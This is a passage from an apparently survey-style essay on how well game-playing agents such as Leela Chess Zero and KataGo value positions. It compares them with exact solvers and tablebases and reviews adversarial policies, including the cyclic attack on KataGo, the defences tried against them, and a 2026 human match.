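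Researchers could study the value head with the methods they already use for moves. They could take pairs of positions that differ in one tactical detail, patch one square at a time and measure the change in the predicted result instead of in a move's probability. In the mate in two, for example, they could check whether restoring the suppressed information in the last layer raises Black's winning chance from 1.4% towards 99.8%. If it did, the network would already have calculated what it needed for a correct value; otherwise, the value head would need to learn how to use that information.

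## Checking valuations against exactly solved positions

Looking inside a network can explain how it computes a value, but not whether the value is correct. In a solved game, a computer has worked out the optimal value of every position, so researchers can measure an agent's errors without relying on experts or stronger programs.

Chess as a whole is unsolved, but endgame *tablebases* list the optimal value of every position with only a few pieces left. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced that complete tables for up to seven pieces, including the kings, are free to download. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses such tables to define an error as a move that lowers the optimal value for the player who makes it, so turning a win into a draw is an error but taking longer to win is not.

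Exact solutions have revealed errors in strong programs before. Experts thought the two best programs for Awari, a board game played with seeds, were almost perfect. After researchers solved the game, they found that these programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, as Husna and Müller (2025) recall in *Analysing KataGo*.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong and colleagues tested small AlphaZero-style agents on two games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. An exact solver scores every move as a forced win, draw or loss, with higher scores for faster wins and slower losses. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left corner loses.

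The Chomp solver gives each position a *Grundy number*:

$$g(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{\,g(s') : s' \text{ is one move from } s\,\}$$

Here mex means the smallest non-negative whole number missing from the set, so if a player can move to positions numbered 0, 1 and 3, the current position is numbered 2. The position with only the poisoned corner left is numbered 0. The player to move loses under perfect play exactly when the number is 0, so a winning player must always leave the opponent a position numbered 0.

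Kong and colleagues had each agent play 60 games against itself and compared its moves with the solver's. They also tested each agent on 34 to 56 positions reached by random moves. One version of the agent received extra supervision from the solver during training.

| Game and agent | Moves matching the solver | Games with no mismatch | Match in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% |
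| Connect Four, extra supervision | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% |
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9×10, extra supervision | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10×11, extra supervision | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% |

On both Chomp boards, the standard agent lost a winning position with its first move in every game. In the two square-board games that Kong and colleagues print, however, it found a winning move whenever there was one. Square boards have an easy solution. The first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answering each move in one with the same move in the other. The agent's moves follow this rule exactly. The rule no longer works when the board has one extra column, and the agent had not learned another to replace it.

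The Connect Four figures overstate how serious the errors are, because a move that only delays a win or hastens a loss also counts as a mismatch with the solver. In one published game between copies of the standard agent, 8 of the 39 moves are mismatches, but only 5 change the outcome under perfect play. The first player's opening move turns a winning position into a losing one, but the advantage then changes hands several times and the first player wins.

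Games in which a player wins from a lost position also affect the value head, since it learns from final results. In Connect Four, the player who should have lost won from 14.4% of the lost positions, so the training data labelled those positions as wins. The share was no lower with extra supervision, at 17.4%. This supervision only trained the policy head towards the solver's best moves and did not correct the value head's labels.

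With that help, the agent never made a mistake in full games on the 10×11 board, but it still made mistakes in about one in six random positions. Playing perfectly from the start had kept it in familiar positions. The method needs a solver, so it can't be used for full chess or Go.

Kong and colleagues describe the standard agents as strong but did not test them against outside opponents. They trained each Chomp agent on only 7,000 self-play games and each Connect Four agent on only 14,000. Some of the mistakes might disappear with more training, so the reported figures on them don't measure how far a superhuman agent is from perfect play.

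### Working out a Nim position

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the winner with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, write each number in binary and check whether each column contains an odd or even number of ones:

| Heap | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary sum (1 if odd, 0 if even) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

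The binary sum is 010, or 2. A player who faces a sum of 0 loses against perfect play, because any move changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd, and the opponent can then make every column even again. Here the sum is not 0, so the player to move can force a win. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, which makes every column even, because no other heap has a one in the odd column.

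The resulting position, 1-4-5, shows why a network that judges positions by similarity has trouble. The player to move is lost. Adding or removing one counter gives six neighbouring positions: 0-4-5, 2-4-5, 1-3-5, 1-5-5, 1-4-4 and 1-4-6. All six are wins for the player to move, so a network that valued 1-4-5 by averaging its neighbours would rate it a certain win. The same is true of every lost position in Nim.

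In Nim, seeing only some of the heaps doesn't help a player judge whether the position is lost. Suppose two visible heaps each contain up to 7 counters, and a hidden third heap is equally likely to contain any number from 0 to 7. Whatever the visible heaps contain, exactly one of the eight possible sizes for the third makes the position lost for the player to move. In chess, seeing half the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead.

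### What AlphaZero-style agents learn about Nim

In *Impartial Games*, Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Nim is an *impartial* game, meaning that both players have the same moves available, unlike in chess, where each side has its own pieces. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. They checked whether the value head gave won positions a positive value and lost positions a negative one. The last column of this table follows from the binary-sum rule.

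| Heaps | Possible positions | Value head correct | Positions won for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis compare these results with the 50% expected from guessing, but most Nim positions are won, so a network that always predicted a win would have done just as well with five heaps. It would have done far better with six or seven, if the 10,000 random positions used in those tests were a fair sample. The 90% is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned the rule, although it did recognise some lost positions.

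With seven heaps, the value head rated the positions after the possible first moves at close to 0. These values are useless as a guide to perfect play but may predict the results of self-play fairly well, since two players who can't find the winning moves should each win about half the time.

Some individual errors fit the explanation from similarity. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to remove the whole heap of 10. The value head gave +0.62 to removing nine of the ten counters, which loses. The search chose the right move at 65,536 simulations, but not at 1,024. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the value head correctly gave −0.99 to the move the policy head rated highest, but four million simulations still didn't find the winning move, which can happen when the search rarely explores it.

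To test whether the network limited the agent, Zhou and Riis replaced it with lookup tables in the five-heap game. The table for choosing moves was about twice as accurate as the policy head, but the table of values was no better than the value head. The evidence that the network limited the agent is therefore much stronger for choosing moves than for valuing positions.

The agent learned another version of the game, in which each player owns certain heaps, within ten rounds of training. The best strategy in that version is to remove one counter at a time, which is simpler in every way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the problem of parity.

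*NIM*, from Queen Mary University of London, reports that also showing the network the previous position can help in Nim, because the network can learn to offset the change the opponent has just made. Kong and colleagues tried something similar in Chomp, where one move can remove a large block of squares, and found no improvement.

Zhou and Riis call an agent a *champion* if it gets the best result from the starting position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every position. A champion can be far from an expert. In Nim with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by taking the heap of two. Every move after that removes one counter, so neither player can make a mistake. An agent could therefore become champion by memorising the first move, even if it couldn't tell whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even, which determines who wins.

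### Leela Chess Zero and the tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela with tablebases for three and four pieces, leaving out positions where every move leads to the same result. The thesis behind the paper, Haque's *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), added an ending with five pieces. These are the shares of positions in which Leela's move changed a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss:

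| Pieces, including kings | Policy head alone | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.0092% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four | 0.2306% | 0.0034% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
| Five | 1.8573% | 0.0857% | 0.0516% | 0.0278% |

The policy head alone was wrong in 5 of about 54,000 three-piece positions and 47,581 of 20.6 million four-piece positions (about 0.2%). A network from the same training run, after only 60 updates, was wrong in 10% of the four-piece positions. Search removed nearly all of the trained network's remaining errors.

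The error rate rises steeply with the number of pieces, but the five-piece figure comes from a 1% sample of a single ending, queen and rook against queen, which may be harder than most. The network dates from 2021, and newer ones are stronger. Some of its errors seem to come from too little training on some kinds of position. Haque grouped positions by how many moves the win or loss takes, and the policy head did worst in the groups with the fewest positions, even when the win was short.

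Stockfish, whose network has a different design, makes such errors too. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two programs without search in endings of three to five pieces, with both set to a similar, reduced strength. Stockfish made errors in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. In endings with a queen and rook against a pawn, 87% of Stockfish's errors came when the pawn was under attack, although a human player would rarely miss capturing it.

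### KataGo against an exact solver

Some Go endgames split into separate local battles, so a solver can analyse each one and combine the results exactly. Husna and Müller gave KataGo 22 problems of this kind, in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's policy head chose a winning move 58% of the time, and 100 visits of search raised this to 74%.

They also had KataGo, with 500 visits per move, play against the solver from a larger and easier set of winning endgames. KataGo held the win in 90.8% of them. This is the most direct measurement here of how far a superhuman agent is from perfect play, but it covers only positions that people had constructed for the purpose.

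As the search grew to 102,400 visits, KataGo's success rate first rose and then began to fall. In one problem that White can win, KataGo rated White's chances below 40% after every move, and most of the search eventually went to a losing move. In another, it found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing move when the search was larger. Winning and losing moves all had high estimated win rates, so the estimates did little to distinguish them. Husna and Müller found that KataGo often misjudged long corridors of territory, where it preferred a simple capture worth slightly less.

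KataGo also made many small errors that did not change the result. In 345 positions where one move was worth more than any other by exact theory, KataGo with 100 visits always kept the win but played that move only 74% of the time.

### Fortresses

A *fortress* in chess is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break, even with a large advantage in material. Engines have often reported a winning advantage in such positions, because a hand-written evaluation formula counts the extra material and search usually doesn't look far enough ahead to find the draw. No single move reveals the draw, since the attacker can shuffle pieces for a long time and still be a rook ahead. A draw under the fifty-move rule takes 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

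In an example from ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, White is far behind in material and can draw only by sacrificing a bishop and then advancing pawns until they seal off the board. A person can see that Black's pieces will not get through, but engines chose another move and lost. *Diversifying AI* (2023) included several fortresses in a set of positions meant to challenge AlphaZero.

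A value head has an advantage over a material count in fortress positions, because it learns from game results and a fortress ends in a draw. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, using a newer type of network, built a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position and drew. In one position from the game, a related network without search gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8%. It estimated a 2.2% chance of a win, 76.3% of a draw and 21.5% of a loss, for a value of −0.19. The value under optimal play is 0, but −0.19 could be a fair forecast if the defender sometimes makes mistakes.

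This example shows that a learned value can recognise a fortress, but the network's developers chose it, so it doesn't show how often current engines succeed. One participant in the discussion of *Generalisation isn't actually that important* suggests that Stockfish's developers could fix the problem, but that the fix hasn't been worth the extra complexity. That is plausible, since an engine gains few points from recognising positions that rarely arise. A fair comparison would need a fixed set of fortresses and similar-looking wins, with proven results for both.

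### When a wrong value matters

An agent compares moves, so an error matters only if it changes how the moves rank. Haque and colleagues describe an endgame with a queen on each side in which one queen move wins and another only draws. Leela's value head gave the winning move 0.35 instead of 1, and the drawing move 0.01. The first value is far too low, but it is still the higher of the two, so the search quickly found the win.

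In an ending with a king and pawn on each side, a smaller difference in value had a worse effect on play. The value head valued the winning pawn move at 0.11 and a drawing king move at 0.15. The policy head gave the winning move a higher probability, but the values led the search to choose the drawing move until about 2,700 simulations, when it switched to the winning one. In a five-piece ending, the search chose a winning move up to 36 simulations, then a drawing move until about 80,000.

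Other values disagree with the tablebase but may still be accurate in practice, because a value head forecasts results between imperfect players. In one position, Leela gave a drawing king move a value of 0.91. If copies of Leela played 100 games from there and the stronger side won 91 and drew 9, the value would be accurate for self-play. If 95 of the games were drawn, it would be wrong about self-play as well as perfect play. Haque and colleagues did not run this test, and we can't determine from the tablebase alone whether the value is wrong about both or only about perfect play.

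Such forecasts can be useful against people. Even the world's best players make errors in simple endings, according to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, so a position that is drawn with perfect play may still offer good winning chances.

Combining exact values with learned estimates can itself lead to bad play. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) explains that Leela would sometimes give away material in a position it rated as a 99% win to reach one that the tablebase listed as a certain win. The exact value was correct, but the tables Leela used didn't show how to make progress, so it sometimes played badly afterwards.

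Search can also hide errors completely, as it did for the noughts-and-crosses agent that Grupen and colleagues studied. The agent's wrong values did no harm in normal play, but someone who used them to study the game would draw false conclusions.

### From small games to whole ones

The University of Alberta (2024) group behind the tablebase studies acknowledges that distance from perfect play can be measured only in special endgames, because nobody knows the optimal value of most opening and middle-game positions in chess or Go. An error rate from five-piece endings can't simply be extended to positions with 32 pieces. Full games contain attacks, long-term plans and far more possible moves, but agents also practise them most. Results from Nim could overstate agents' errors in chess, because few chess positions depend entirely on whether a count is odd or even.

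Zhou and Riis constructed a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy head assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move. Its value head rated the position at 0.81 after the winning move and −0.63 after the losing one, so the search found the win almost at once. In this case, a weakness seen in Nim affected the policy head but not the value head.

Forced checkmates provide exact answers in more complicated positions, and Leela has missed some of them. Zhou and Riis give an example from a game against Stockfish, a mate in five that Leela failed to find after more than a million simulations. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela searched 60 million positions in a composed puzzle and gave its best move a 5.9% chance of winning, although there was a forced mate. These examples prove that large errors in value can remain after a great deal of search, but they can't be used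 to estimate how common such errors are, because people collected them from positions where engines fail.

Tablebase error rates count every position equally, so an error in one position out of a million hardly affects them, even if an opponent could steer the game into that position.

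## Searching for opponents that exploit the valuations

To find mistakes that an opponent can cause on purpose, researchers train a second agent solely to beat the first. The second agent's strategy, called an *adversarial policy*, may do badly against other opponents.

### Best responses and exploitability

A *best response* to a player is the strategy that does best against that particular player. The player's *exploitability* is how far a best response pushes the player's average result below what perfect play would achieve:

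$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^{*} - \min_{\sigma}\, v(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here v(π, σ) is the average result of policy π against an opponent σ, and v* is the game's optimal value, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the rounds and loses 25%, so the player averages −0.25 and has an exploitability of 0.25.

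Finding an exact best response means going through the whole game, which is impossible for Go. *Approximate exploitability* proposes training an opponent to approximate one instead. If the first agent's policy stays fixed, its opponent faces a one-player problem, to which ordinary reinforcement learning can be applied. The trained opponent may fall short of a true best response, so its results give only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. In two small games with known answers, neural networks trained this way reached between 86% and 97% of the exact figure.

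Ordinary matches can badly understate how exploitable an agent is. In a small version of poker, a program close to equilibrium won only about 30% as much from a weak agent as a best response could have.

In chess and Go, exploitability has a different drawback. It is the same for an excellent player with one losing line as for a player who always resigns, because both lose every game to a best response. The paper therefore suggests also measuring how much training the opponent needs, but this can mislead too. The paper's trained opponent beat an early version of a chess agent but not later ones, possibly because it had no wins against them to learn from.

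In Go, the trained opponent learned to beat an AlphaZero agent at every amount of search tested, though finding the exploit took longer with more search. But its wins depended on how the computer scored the final board. Human players would have removed the dead stones before counting, and AlphaZero would have won those games.

### Adding stones that change nothing

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for single positions instead of whole strategies. They took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, such as a stone deep inside territory one side already controls.

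They used KataGo with 800 simulations as the judge. Let V be the judge's estimate of the winning chance, v the estimate of the agent under test, s the original position and s′ the altered one. In their stricter test, an attack on the value head succeeded if

$$|V(s)-V(s')| \le 0.1, \qquad |v(s)-V(s)| \le 0.15, \qquad |v(s')-V(s')| \ge 0.7$$

For example, the judge's value might fall from 0.95 to 0.93 after the change, while the agent's falls from 0.90 to 0.15. One extra stone was enough in 86% of games against KataGo's network without search, and two stones were enough in 94%.

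Search made the attack harder. Lan and colleagues gave KataGo 50 simulations and lowered the valuation error required for a successful attack to 0.5. Two extra stones then caused such an error in 11 of 19 games and led KataGo to choose a losing move in 13.

These rates make the errors seem more common than they are, because an attack on a game succeeded if it found a single bad position among about 600,000 candidates. In the stricter test, the program tried an average of about 45,000 altered positions per game against KataGo's value head, so the errors are rare, but a computer can find them.

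Many of the mistakes were obvious to people. Lan and colleagues showed 100 examples to three amateurs, who quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless. The amateurs recognised every bad move that a network chose without search, and 70% of those chosen with search. In one position, KataGo with 50 simulations rescued four of its own stones instead of capturing a much larger enemy group.

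Go networks receive the most recent moves as input, and Lan and colleagues found that the agents were vulnerable partly because they relied too heavily on the last one. Averaging KataGo's move probabilities over two orderings of the same moves reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move from 84% of games to 58%. Apart from rules about repetition, the order of the moves does not affect who is winning, so this sensitivity is an artefact.

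Leela Zero's value head was harder to fool with these attacks than KataGo's, even though KataGo was the stronger agent and won more than 99% of the games between them.

Lan and colleagues could not steer a real game into the positions they found. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, add that the altered move history implies KataGo has just played a pointless stone. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign.

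### Training an opponent against KataGo

Wang and colleagues tried to beat KataGo using only legal moves. KataGo did not learn during the attack. Their adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but could not read the network's parameters. Anyone who downloads the program has at least this much access.

The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It trained only on the positions where it was to move, since the aim was not to imitate KataGo. The team also changed the tree search so that, on KataGo's turns, it picked a move at random according to KataGo's own policy head. The search handled the adversary's turns much as AlphaZero's does.

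This change makes unsound traps attractive to the adversary. Suppose a trap fails if KataGo finds one simple reply, but its policy head gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search would soon concentrate on the reply and reject the trap. The adversary's search tries that reply only once in 50 visits, so the trap keeps its high value.

The adversary would have learned little from losing every game to a superhuman player, so it started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the strongest network, Wang and colleagues gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

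### The passing attack

Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could have captured them. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended.

The match used a scoring rule written for computers, under which dead stones stay on the board unless a player captures them. The adversary's scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them, while the adversary scored all of its own corner.

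Lan and colleagues dismissed this result because KataGo would have won under the usual human procedure of removing dead stones before counting. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under the scoring rule used in the games, among others, and that they had configured it to play by that rule. KataGo won only 1.2% of 250 games, although its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move.

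The value head was therefore clearly wrong under the rules in force. But the critics were right that it misjudged when to stop playing, not which groups were alive or who controlled the board. A small amount of search was also enough to stop the attack, which no longer worked once KataGo had 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a move outside its own secure territory was available, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. The patch also created a small weakness, because it sometimes forced KataGo to move first in a standoff where whoever moves first loses stones.

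### The cyclic attack

Training a new adversary against the patched KataGo produced a different attack, which does not depend on passing or on the scoring rule. It took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's own training, and one million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. These are its results against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
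| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. With 4,096 visits, KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the adversary and lost 97.3%, an average result of −0.946 on a scale from −1 (all losses) to 1 (all wins).

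The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it with both colours. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary, so no single rating scale can represent all these results.

In a game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The decisive fight took place in the upper left of the board. A chain of black stones formed a closed ring around a small white group that looked dead, while more white stones gradually closed in from outside.

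White, the adversary, opened with weak moves, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began the small group that would become the centre of the ring. Elsewhere it played close to the edge and let KataGo take the middle of the board. From move 74, White slowly surrounded the black ring while KataGo mostly played elsewhere.

Until White's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with one straightforward move. According to Wang and colleagues, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. KataGo did not play it, and after move 189 the ring could not escape. Play went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

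In most of the games that the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99% for nearly the whole game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. In one game it swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a fight in which the players took turns recapturing single stones. The adversary's own estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

KataGo's author, David Wu, thinks that the network miscounts the liberties of rings because information about them passes from stone to stone around the ring and is counted again when it returns to where it started. If the network counts a ring's four liberties three times, for example, it might treat the group as having twelve. A group with twelve liberties would be in no danger, which would explain why KataGo left the ring undefended.

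### Why more search did not solve it

Search could in principle correct the error by reading ahead to the capture. An expert on the team selected ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with the 1,600 visits it had used in those games, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000 visits.

The adversary adapted to this by setting deeper traps. With 1,600 visits, KataGo made its fatal mistake an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. With 10 million visits, against an adversary with more training, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five.

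Extra visits often fail to help because the value head makes the same mistake about the ring in position after position until the capture.

### People and other programs

People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server. The player builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, surrounds KataGo's stones in turn, and secures the capture before KataGo defends. The player also needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

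Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. The attack is therefore a general plan rather than an exact sequence of moves that happens to work against one network.

The attack also works on other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent. Human players have had more success with the attack. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when the program was using 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, SAI and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent.

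Wu confirmed the weakness in KataGo and suggested that similar programs generally have trouble evaluating ring-shaped groups. So if several of them rate such a group as safe, they may all be making the same mistake.

### Looking for the cause inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring but left the best move, the number of liberties and the fate of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless gave the two positions very different values.

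The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out in other pairs, but not when the researchers moved a stone near a ring that was already broken. They also changed in later versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions.

These channels clearly respond to rings, but the error may start elsewhere. The versions trained on rings differed from the older ones in earlier layers, especially from about layer 21. Wang and colleagues also did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo's valuation would change.

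### Three attempts at a defence

Any beginner can learn to watch out for rings after a short explanation, so a superhuman program might be expected to learn it easily. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one:

| Defended agent | New attack | Agent's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
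| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, many stones in atari | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The oldest defence is part of KataGo's own training. In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from ring positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. He had prepared many of these positions by hand. Some showed the same group with different numbers of liberties, so that the network would have to learn to count them.

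The defence worked against the original adversary, which won only 5.9% of its games against a May 2023 network, even when that network played without search. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits. The defence did increase the compute needed for an attack. The extra training took about 1,150 GPU-days, nearly as much as the total of about 1,200 that the original adversary had needed to reach a 94% win rate against the undefended network.

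In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one in return. The superko rule forbids that recapture, and the adversary arranges the exchange so that it brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues note that the exchange would not have helped KataGo even without superko. More search weakened this attack faster than it did the cyclic attacks.

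For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary. Given some search, KataGo quickly learned to beat that adversary in more than 95% of games, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training had partly protected KataGo.

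The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. A person would see these as minor variations on one trick, but what KataGo learned from one variation did not reliably protect it against the next. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited how many variations the training could cover.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's suggestion that convolutions caused the vulnerability. They trained a *vision transformer*, a network that uses attention layers instead of convolutions. A retrained adversary still won 78% of its games against the transformer. The original adversary, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% when the transformer used 512 visits.

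Convolutions therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which neither side may exploit a mistake that both share. They did not test this with a different training method, and they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness.

### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

A July 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, gives a very different picture of KataGo's strength. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points.

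Shin also had far more time than KataGo. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by 4.5 points. According to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), this was the first time a professional had beaten KataGo in an official game. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reported that Shin won the third game by 11.5 points in 221 moves, taking the match 2–1.

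Shin planned to protect the lead in the second game. According to 羊城晚报, Shin chose a long, complicated corner sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin came under heavy pressure in the middle game and at one point expected to lose, but then played the endgame precisely. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report by 信報, describes the third game as mainly a contest for territory, with no fierce fighting.

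This is almost the opposite of the cyclic attack, in which the attacker gives up most of the board and relies on one capture to win. Shin, the world's best player, had to play good Go throughout and still needed a head start. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they are evidence that KataGo is well above human level in ordinary play.

信報 put Shin's winning chance at the start of the third game at 99%. If Shin had had a 99% chance in each of the three games, the probability of losing at least one would have been only about 3%. The figure is more likely the winning chance of a player of KataGo's strength taking over Shin's side.

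羊城晚报 also explains why people avoid fighting KataGo. When an AI program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, it almost certainly has a good reply ready. Avoiding the fight is sensible in ordinary games, but Pelrine won by assuming that KataGo had no good reply when it left rings undefended. KataGo leaves them undefended because it misjudges them.

### Hollow valuations or one deep gap

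Wang and colleagues tried several simple strategies against KataGo, such as playing random moves, filling in the edge of the board or mirroring its moves. None of them worked well once KataGo had four visits per move. The adversary that found the cyclic attack needed a million training games and arrived at one elaborate plan. KataGo also correctly evaluated the rest of the board as far in its favour, and it would have won easily without the capture. These results are some evidence against the idea that its valuations rest on surface patterns that only look like knowledge of Go, since many kinds of strange play should then defeat it.

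The opposite reading is that KataGo's knowledge is sound apart from one deep gap. Pairs of positions that differ by a single stone support this, since breaking the ring greatly changed KataGo's valuation. Training on rings also changed the network most in the same few channels of layer 26.

KataGo also has weaknesses unrelated to rings. The gift attack exploits one, and meaningless stones misled KataGo at low amounts of search. Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which Black can win simply by connecting any two black groups that White threatens to separate. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Partway through its training, the cyclic adversary was winning by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. That method worked only against KataGo without search.

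The known weaknesses are probably the easiest to find, because nothing in training pushes an adversary towards a new method once it has one that wins. The cyclic attack appeared only after the researchers had blocked the passing attack. Four of the six new attacks on the defended agents came from adversaries that had already learned the cyclic attack, so their use of rings is not surprising. The other two adversaries were trained from an earlier one that did not use rings. One found the gift attack, but the other arrived at rings on its own, which suggests that rings are an unusually large weakness.

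KataGo's valuations are generally reliable when both sides are trying to play good Go, but they have several weaknesses, and the one involving ring-shaped groups is serious enough to lose it almost any game. Greater strength did not remove this weakness and may have made it easier to exploit. A very early version often survived the adversary's attacks on its large groups, apparently because it played many unnecessary defensive moves. Later versions relied on their valuations enough to leave those moves out.

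## Teaching people what the agents know

When people play better after learning an idea from an agent, the idea works outside the network that produced it. People don't share the network's layers or its self-play games, so an error that depends on either shouldn't help them. Whether an idea helps other players is therefore a test of insight, although a shortcut can also pass as long as opponents defend badly.

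The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers measure improvement. They can count wins, check moves against proven solutions, or compare them with an agent's choices. The last method is the easiest in chess and Go, but a person who copied one of the agent's mistakes would also appear to improve.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero's search

Probes detect only concepts that people have already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that nobody had defined and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; preprint 2023).

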